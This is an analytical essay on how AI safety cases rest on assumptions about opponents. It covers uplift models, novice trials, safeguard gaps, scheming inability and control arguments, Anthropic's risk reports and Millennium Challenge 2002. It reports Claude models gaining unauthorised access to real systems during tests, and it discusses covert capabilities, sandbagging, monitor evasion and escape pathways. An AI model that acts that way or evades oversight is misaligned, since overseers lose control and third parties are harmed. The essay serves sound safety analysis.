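Suppose the red team needed 20 extra weeks. The developer calculates an uplift of 0.011 and releases the model. If real attackers need only 10 extra weeks, the uplift is 0.046 and the developer should not have released it. The test results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on assuming that attackers are no faster than the testers. The uplift reaches the limit at about 13.5 extra weeks, so the developer can state the premise as "attackers need at least about 13.5 extra weeks". This is more useful than "novices cannot defeat our safeguards", because a single novice who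 gets through in eight weeks is some evidence against the 13.5-week premise.

An average of 20 weeks can also mislead. If half of the attackers need 10 extra weeks and the other half need 30, the average is still 20, but the uplift doubles to 0.022 because the fast half add more risk than the slow half remove. If two of the ten attackers have the shared jailbreak and the other eight need the full 20 weeks, the uplift is 0.037, which is over the limit.

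A shared jailbreak also breaks the third assumption, since one person's discovery helps everyone else. Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. This works because attackers need months to cause the harm. If they could do it within days, a developer probably couldn't react fast enough, a problem that Clymer and colleagues acknowledge but leave open.

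### What trials with real novices have found

The time-cost curves need data on what novices can do with and without a model. Three trials published in 2026 provide some.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent study, which RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill worked through three chains of hacking exercises. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. However, most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

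This seems to support a fairly low ceiling on what an assumed novice can do, but two details count against that. First, half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, but only 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The models may have been more lenient than they would be with a real attack, because the exercises were legitimate, but a few extra messages is a much smaller delay than 20 extra weeks. Second, the AI helped novices most with the early questions, and the researchers think it may have given them the motivation to continue as well as some basic skills. The uplift formula, however, uses the same patience distribution with or without the assistant. If the protected assistant in the worked example raised novices' average patience from 10 weeks to 13, that alone would bring the uplift to 0.033.

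*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human overseer did little beyond dealing with frozen processes. The test did not include novices, and no defenders were trying to stop the agents, but anyone able to install the program could presumably have done the same. Those models were available by April, so the human trial was already out of date as a measure of what novices could do when RAND published it in late May.

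Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal lab experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the two groups correspond roughly to the "none" and "pre" curves.

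The study found no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% without it) and tended to get further in all the tasks. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

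This result is weak evidence that novices gain little, because so few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real lone wolf would have to set up. But they had only 156 hours, and a serious attacker could spend far more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

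The trial also doesn't show that a lack of hands-on skill was what held people back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as getting the materials right. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made laboratory work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway, as Rodriguez et al. acknowledge, but part of the low success rate came from bad advice, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes. A limit on novices based on this trial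 therefore partly reflects the limits of mid-2025 models.

Attackers who lack experience can also gain it during an attempt. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in a few weeks without supervision, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and base these estimates on their laboratory experience rather than a trial. If they are right about the basic skills, someone who meets the definition of a novice at the start of a 40-week attempt may no longer meet it halfway through.

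The third trial found a much larger effect, on computer-based biology questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each was randomly assigned to work either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to several AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is larger than the ratio of those percentages.) On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered using only the internet, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

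Answering questions is much closer to "requests fulfilled" than to "attempt succeeds", so this result is compatible with the weak effect in the laboratory. The more worrying finding for a safety case is that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This finding comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, which is less informative than a curve based on measured evasion times would be. But a developer that assumes evasion takes many weeks would have to explain why these people showed no such difficulty.

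The models also often did better alone than novices did with them. The novices were using the models badly, and they may improve with practice. Novices tested this year will probably be less skilled at using AI than novices later in the life of the safety case.

### Attackers outside the case, and numbers that experts guess

The uplift calculation leaves out criminal groups, trained scientists and states. Someone with a doctorate and a laboratory has less to learn from a model than a novice does, but is much closer to succeeding, so even a little help might matter more. Suppose one skilled team a year joins the ten novices in the worked example, and the assistant raises the team's chance of success from 20% to 25%. The team would add 0.05 to the uplift, compared with 0.011 from the novices, and would exceed the whole limit on its own.

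Clymer and colleagues would answer that C1 covers this, because the safety case applies only if the developer shows that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold by helping anyone else. They also present their work as one possible path to justifying a low risk, for one route to harm. The answer is logically fair, but in practice much of the safety case then depends on C1, which rests on one line of evidence, "expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results", whereas the risk from novices gets an entire mathematical model. None of the three trials can supply the missing evidence about non-novices in biology, because both biology trials recruited only novices.

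The model's numbers are open to a similar objection. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how patient they are and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Nobody has good data on how many lone wolves attempt mass murder with biological weapons each year, and the model's result is proportional to that number. With 27 attempts a year instead of 10, the worked example exceeds its limit even if the safeguards perform as tested.

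The laboratory trial shows how far off such estimates can be. Before it began, its designers assumed that 18.8% of the people without AI and 40.4% of those with it would complete the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Overestimating success is the cautious error, but the experts also underestimated how many beginners would grow cells without AI.

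The paper acknowledges that it uses a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argues that an uncertain model is generally better than none. It recommends conservative choices but warns that too many would leave developers "crying wolf".

Assuming a more dangerous attacker does not always make an uplift estimate more conservative. In the worked example, raising novices' average patience from 10 weeks to 20 triples the uplift to 0.033. Uplift peaks at 0.041 when average patience is about 36 weeks, then falls to 0.028 at 100 weeks, back under the limit, because most attackers that patient would finish without the assistant. The total risk is then very high, at about 0.36 successes a year, but the model is responsible for little of it. A developer that assumed extremely patient attackers to be on the safe side would therefore wrongly pass its own test. It has to calculate uplift across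 the whole plausible range of patience and use the highest value.

If two experts disagree about whether an assistant is safe, they can at least enter their own figures into the model and see whether they differ on how many attackers there are, how patient those attackers are, or how strong the safeguards are.

### When the tested safeguards are not running

A developer can describe its attackers correctly and still be wrong about the safeguards they will face. One claim under C2 is that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment. This claim can fail if the deployed safeguards have gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology safeguards had been missing from part of its traffic for eleven months.

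The safeguards are classifiers that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025. Until April 2026, they did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

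These users needed no effort to evade the safeguards, whatever the red team had found elsewhere. The remaining barrier was getting hired by one of the outside vendors that screened the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that a would-be attacker could probably have done so. A developer that had filled in the "access" field with "ordinary user accounts" would have left these contractors out.

Anthropic later had a model check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That may well be true, but if so, it is because the contractors had good intentions and mostly short conversations, since the classifiers were off.

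Anthropic's first risk report, in February, rated the risk as very low while the gap was still open. That report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and Anthropic has since raised the rating to low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the revision concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there are other problems of this type that it does not know about.

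More red-teaming of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because the classifiers worked wherever they ran. The false premise was that the safeguards cover everyone who can reach the model, which is much easier to test than any premise about attackers. The developer can list every route to the model, including those for contractors and staff, and regularly use each one to send a harmless request that the classifiers should block. If the model answers any of these requests, the premise is false.

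## The model as the opponent: inability and control arguments

A developer worried about misuse has to estimate who its attackers will be. If the opponent is the model, the developer can test it directly, so an upper limit on its ability should be easier to support. But a test only measures performance on a few artificial tasks, and a claim about real harm requires several more assumptions.

### From a test score to a claim about harm

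In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) spelled out these assumptions for hacking. They chose an inability argument because it was the simplest kind and because developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

The claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk is too vague to test, so the developer splits it into *risk models*, each combining a threat actor, a kind of harm and a target. In the template's example, the AI model must not raise a technical non-expert to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice", at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer can't test this on a working power station, so it uses a *proxy task* that is safe to run and should predict the dangerous ability. In this example, the proxy task is a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text.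 The developer then picks a setting, such as an automated agent with some human oversight, runs the test and compares the score with an apprentice's.

| Step | What the developer assumes | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall claim to risk model | It has found the easiest routes to harm, and a model that fails at those will fail at harder ones | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
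| Risk model to proxy task | The puzzles predict real ability, and the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do | Evaluators have a commercial reason to pick tasks the model is bad at |
| Proxy task to setting | The settings cover the ways attackers would use the model | An attacker could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model |
| Setting to result | The testers brought out the model's full ability | States may have better training data, and people who find improvements may not publish them |

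The assumption about easy and hard routes seems the weakest. People usually learn the easy parts of hacking first, but a model might not.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that later versions attach probabilities. The table contains six assumptions, since the first two rows have two each. If a developer is 95% sure of each assumption and the six are independent, it can be only about 74% sure that all of them hold. The model might still be harmless if one fails, but the developer would need another argument to show it.

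The template has no test for new kinds of attack because nobody knows in advance what to test for, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this plan: the harm could spread faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

This inability argument no longer holds for the leading models. Claude Code solved all the hacking exercises from RAND's trial, including those that almost no human participant had finished. A developer that filled in the template honestly today would probably find that its model scores above the apprentice. The template would still be useful, because the developer could see that it needed a different argument.

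### Two abilities that a scheming model is supposed to need

Hacking by a non-expert still involves a human attacker. For harm that a model causes on its own, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

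A developer can make the product small by making any one factor small. Balesni and colleagues call an argument about the first factor *scheming inability*. The second factor is about alignment, meaning whether the model has the aims its developers intended. Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too immature to support a safety case. The third factor is small if the model could not do the harm even if nobody tried to stop it (*harm inability*), or if safeguards would stop it (*harm control*).

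Google DeepMind argued for the first factor in its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It held that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. One is stealth, the ability to act against its overseers without being caught. The other is situational awareness, which means knowing what it is, where it is running and who is watching. With *S* for stealth and *A* for awareness, the argument is:

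severe harm through scheming requires *S* and *A*

so if *S* is missing, or *A* is missing, there is no severe harm through scheming

DeepMind therefore needed only one of the two to be missing. Finding both missing may add little margin, because the same testers examined the same model in both cases. Suppose each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both findings are wrong only 1% of the time. But if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if it underperformed on purpose, both findings would probably be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

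So the evidence for the second premise, that the model lacks one of the abilities, is only as good as the tests. That premise also applies only to the model DeepMind tested. The first premise, that severe harm needs both abilities, is meant to hold for any model, and events in 2026 gave some reason to doubt it.

Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They did so even though their instructions wrongly described a simulation without internet access; a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model also needs little stealth to go unnoticed if nobody is checking what it did. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant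 transcripts.

These incidents don't refute DeepMind's premise, because the harm was far from severe and a model can break into the wrong system without scheming. DeepMind could add that scheming is strategic and covert by definition, so a model without stealth and awareness cannot do it. But then the safety case covers only harm that fits the definition, and a reader might easily take it to cover everything a misbehaving model could do. If the premise is instead a factual claim about what severe harm requires, its truth depends on how closely people supervise the model. The CrowdStrike example that outside reviewers raised against the Gemini case points to the same problem.

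### Granting the model hostile intent

In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model will try to cause harm. This sets the first two factors in the formula to 1, so the argument relies entirely on the third. The developer therefore does not have to prove anything about the model's aims.

It still needs a ceiling on ability. Goemans and colleagues define a control argument as the claim that a system "is not capable of X, given existing safeguards", which makes it an inability argument with the safeguards included in the setting. As a rough picture, let *c* be the model's capability, *h* the capability needed to cause the harm when nothing stands in the way, and *s* the extra capability needed to get past the safeguards. Then

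inability: *c* < *h*

control: *c* < *h* + *s*

The inequalities reduce real capability to a single number, but they show when each argument fails as models improve. The inability argument fails first, when *c* passes *h*. The control argument holds until *c* reaches *h* + *s*, and better safeguards can postpone that point.

The developer also has to estimate *s*. Balesni and colleagues say the developer must test the safeguards extensively with a red team playing the hostile model. If the red team is less able than the model, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. A new model can overtake the red team without any visible sign, so the developer has to compare the two every time it deploys a more capable model.

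A limit on a model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down is especially valuable here. Balesni and colleagues note that scheming would be much easier to detect in a model that can reason only in human-readable text. If a model can work out a complicated plan without writing it down, its overseers lose much of the evidence they rely on.

### Anthropic's claims from the pilot to April 2026

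Anthropic has published a series of these arguments about its own models, which show how the assumed ceiling on capability changed. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no coherent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out sabotage undetected.

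The words "reliably" and "without detection" matter because Anthropic was not claiming that the model was harmless. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the work, Bowman (2025) said that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. The analysis took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe. Bowman found that the usual division into capability, alignment and control arguments did not work well for the models of the time, and the pilot combined all three.

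In February 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4.6 and called the risk "very low but not negligible". It had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" judgements about whether a model was capable enough to need one. The report's third claim was that Opus 4.6 could not undermine Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. This limit on capability is narrower than the one in the pilot, but more depends on it, because if a model can distort the assessment, the company loses its main evidence about how the model will behave.

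Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed later that month and was the first to cover several kinds of risk together. Its section on sabotage first described what Anthropic expected from its experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training, then discussed the alignment assessment. Both are mainly reasons to think that a model will not attempt sabotage. By then, a good deal of the argument depended on the middle factor in the formula, which Balesni and colleagues had considered too uncertain to rely on.

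Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026 covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It considered several of the relevant abilities separately, including opaque reasoning (reasoning that leaves no readable trace), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

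*Covert Capabilities*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives the rate at which models completed a hidden harmful objective without a monitor noticing. The rate was about 4% to 5% for Mythos Preview, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 and under 1% for a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6. These figures support the claim that Mythos Preview could not *reliably* sabotage anything undetected, but they are much less reassuring if a model tries often. At 4.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 60%. In practice someone would probably catch the model along the way, but not every failed attempt is detected, because sometimes the model just doesn't finish the task.

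### The eight claims of August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the most formal version of the argument. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including undermining safety research, corrupting later models, escaping the company's control and interfering with government decisions.

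Anthropic first divides the total risk by where it comes from:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

It then divides the first term into three types of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that is not prevented.

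| Type of misalignment | How likely | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, since Anthropic has seen it | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no rating | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | low together with expected harm (Claim 4) | see left | low (Claim 5) |

The multiplication is correct by definition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts it for that reason in *Anthropic Risk Report* but doubts it is useful, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. The table's entries are all words, so a reader cannot multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" and check the answer.

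Most of the entries in the table depend on Claim 1, which is not listed there. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight it uses to judge and limit their behaviour. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of opaque reasoning, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

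A made-up example shows why so much depends on Claim 1. Suppose that before testing there is a one in 100 chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests then find nothing. If the model is bad at hiding misalignment, the tests might catch a dangerous model 95% of the time, and the clean result lowers the chance to about one in 2,000. If the model is good at hiding it, the tests might catch it only 10% of the time, and the chance is still about one in 111. If Anthropic is 90% sure that the model is bad at hiding misalignment, the overall chance is about one in 730, and two-thirds of that comes from the 10% possibility that Claim 1 is false. More tests of the same kind would barely reduce this part of the risk.

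Claim 3 has a related weakness. In four supporting sub-claims, Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. It concludes that the four together make such misalignment "very unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but the first and last both assume that Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour, so they depend on Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

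Claims 5 and 6 are control arguments. For most of the harm a model could do inside the company, Anthropic reasons that the model would probably need several attempts, that staff or monitoring systems would notice at least one, and that the company would then act in time. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if misalignment is pervasive and it has failed to notice. Mowshowitz disagrees even with this, because a company that has missed the problem everywhere is badly placed to contain it. That seems right, and it means the low risk in the table's second row depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

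### Routes that nobody listed

Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. The company argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it can see, and that each is either unlikely or one it would catch. This is the common assumption that a hazard list is complete, but here the opponent may be looking for a hazard the list omits.

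Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic worked on its defences with these eight pathways in mind. Good results against them would be evidence about unlisted pathways only if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning examples the defenders had not prepared for. Mowshowitz also thinks the list leans towards deliberate villainy and leaves out incidental damage, such as the failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic could reply that no list can be complete and that a broad, public one is better than none, which is a good reason to publish the list but does not make it sufficient. Anthropic could better defend the word "sufficient" if it asked people who had not seen the eight pathways to write their own, then counted how many serious ones it had missed.

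Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that a saboteur would find it hard to avoid detection and that few people would have a motive. These reasons assume limits on a human attacker, although the surrounding argument is about a model. Assuming limits on motive is also rarely conservative. The claim's wording leaves unclear which attackers it covers, including whether it covers a hostile state, the obvious one to ask about.

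Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get bigger.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These are defeaters in the sense used in safety cases, and Anthropic deserves credit for naming them. The first just negates Claim 1. To turn it into a signpost, Anthropic would have to say what it expects to see if the claim is failing.

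### Why "very low" became "low"

The claims, taken at face value, support a "very low" rating for the eight pathways. Anthropic instead rated the overall risk "low" because it had become less certain of its reasoning. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic had disclosed three of the four incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Mowshowitz takes them as evidence against the claim that the company would notice misbehaviour, since it found them only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This objection is stronger than it may look, because Anthropic can infer something from an absence of observed misbehaviour only if the models are bad at hiding it and somebody is looking in the right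 place. Claim 1 covers only the first condition. The incidents involved no sophisticated concealment, so they are evidence about the second.

On 4 August, after the cut-off date, AISI reported on its own tests of Mythos 5. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the risk report. A few dozen runs would usually reveal behaviour that occurs in about one run in five, so the failure here was in anticipating the behaviour rather than in detecting a very stealthy model.

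Mowshowitz points out that the higher rating also follows from logic alone. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". Because the total risk is a sum that includes this one, it could not have been "very low", however reassuring the other claims were.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports since the pilot, though its access has varied considerably. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) reviewed two unredacted versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the second. For the August section on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic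 could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to rely on the company's account of the test results.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a related risk, that AI speeds up AI research so much that people lose control of the process. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of the company's internal review.

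For the August report, METR had extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can therefore share most of the evidence and agree on the level of risk, yet disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such a threshold is meant to serve as a refuting observation, so it needs a sharper definition if two careful readers cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

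Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in the August report. Mowshowitz expects AI companies in general to rewrite a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. There can be good reasons to do so, but if a company changes a threshold when a model reaches it, the threshold no longer works as a test.

### Which of these ceilings could evidence refute?

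The headline claims can be compared by asking what kind of limit each one sets and what would count against it.

| Document | Ceiling on the model | How it expresses the limit | Refuting observation in the headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template, 2024 | cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | a score on set puzzles | a score at the apprentice's level |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro case, 2025 | lacks stealth or situational awareness | results on two kinds of test | success on both kinds |
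| Anthropic pilot, 2025 | cannot sabotage reliably without detection | "moderately confident" | none |
| Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | cannot undermine the alignment assessment | "very low but not negligible" risk | none |
| Mythos Preview update, April 2026 | limited in several separate abilities | "very low, but higher" risk | none |
| August 2026 report | unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" | none |

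The older arguments do better in this table, partly because their claims are more limited. A puzzle score is easy to check but provides little evidence about a catastrophe, which is what Anthropic's claims address. Anthropic also reports far more evidence than the template requires. Still, Claim 1 sets no threshold for "strong", so a reader trying to disprove it would not know what success rate to look for.

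Several of the ten fields listed earlier are easy to fill in for a model. The opponent has a name and a version. Money and time become computing power and the length of a run. Attempts and cooperation need more care, because a company may run a model many millions of times, and copies of a model could work together or with a person. Anthropic's pathways include one form of cooperation, in which a model helps a later one. The expiry date most needs an entry. The August report covers the models up to a stated date, but a ceiling also needs a date or an event after which nobody should rely on it.

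Anthropic could rewrite Claim 1 as, for example, two predictions that apply until the end of January 2027 or until a more capable model enters internal use. The first is that Mythos 5 and Model 2 will succeed undetected in fewer than 10% of attempts on a fixed set of tests. The second is that no audit of real transcripts will find deliberate concealment that monitoring had missed. The figures are only examples. The second prediction matters more, because the first could hold even if a model were hiding its ability in tests.

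Such an audit is feasible. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious as the four. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that deceived its overseers without leaving the company's network. An audit for Claim 1 would have to search for concealment.

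## Millennium Challenge 2002: an exercise that stopped testing its assumptions

Testing an assumption about an opponent requires someone to play the opponent, and the result is informative only while that person can act as a real opponent would. In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that roughly met this condition for less than a week.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a simulated war in the Persian Gulf, set in 2007. It ran from 24 July to 15 August and combined 42 linked computer models with live troops, ships and aircraft at nine sites. About 13,500 people took part. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force ("Red") against a US force ("Blue"). His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), finished on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended, is the most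 detailed account of how the test broke down. The report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the request for its release dated from 2013 and had gone through five agencies.

### What the planners assumed about the enemy

Joint Forces Command ran the exercise to assess a way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, hypothesises in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that the US forces of 2007 could carry out such operations against "a determined 2007 enemy". To do so, a standing headquarters would have to understand the enemy well enough and combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure.

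The understanding was supposed to come from an *operational net assessment*, in which staff pooled information from several intelligence systems to predict how the enemy would respond to each US action. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, later regretted promoting it as a "know-all, see-all tool".

The hypothesis therefore depended on an enemy being predictable enough to plan around, and the exercise was meant to test this. The planners also assumed limits on what the enemy commander would be willing to do, which they wrote into a "persona" for him as a rogue general who controlled over half of a Middle Eastern country. They did not intend to test this second assumption.

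General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that Red had "the ability to win" and that the exercise would be "free play", meaning that Red could choose its own actions. Van Riper had reason to want this promise. In an exercise the year before, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the staff running it told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The staff had assumed that future US sensors would find them.

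As Van Riper quotes it, the plan for analysing the results defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not include rejection. Cash said that as an experimenter he wanted a concept to fail and worked hard to make it fail, but the plan did not describe a result that would have counted as failure.

### The strike that Blue's staff missed

On 25 July, Blue and its regional partners issued eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper, playing the enemy general, took the deadline as the likely start of an invasion. He had tried twice to open talks and failed, and the real US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, so he decided to strike first.

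Red's surprise attack by sea and air overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. Van Riper told him that the attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

One warning came in an assessment dated 15 July, which described Red aircraft practising over water in a way consistent with training for a nearly simultaneous missile attack on an important US ship. Another came on 26 July, when Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

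He could not see what Blue was thinking, so his account alone would not show that Blue missed the signs. Cash, who could see both sides, confirmed that it did. At a Pentagon briefing in September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Cash said that the net assessment had "obviously" failed, and that he and his colleagues knew it was failing before Red struck. Blue's staff "had absolutely no idea" that an attack was coming, though Blue's commander sensed it, apparently from talking to other commanders. Cash was there to defend the exercise, so his admission is more convincing than a complaint from Red would be.

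Blue also misjudged how Red would communicate. Red's leaders knew that US forces could intercept electronic messages, so they kept their most sensitive messages off phones and radios. Blue still relied on its technical advantages. The staff who calculated the effects of Blue's attacks believed that once Blue destroyed parts of Red's network, Red would automatically switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper calls this "mirror-imaging", assuming that an opponent will do what you would do in its place.

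The net assessment's own database described how Red communicated, so more intelligence would not have fixed this. The staff gave up the assumption only after detailed briefings on Red's approach. Until then, their model would presumably have shown Blue intercepting messages that Red would never have sent.

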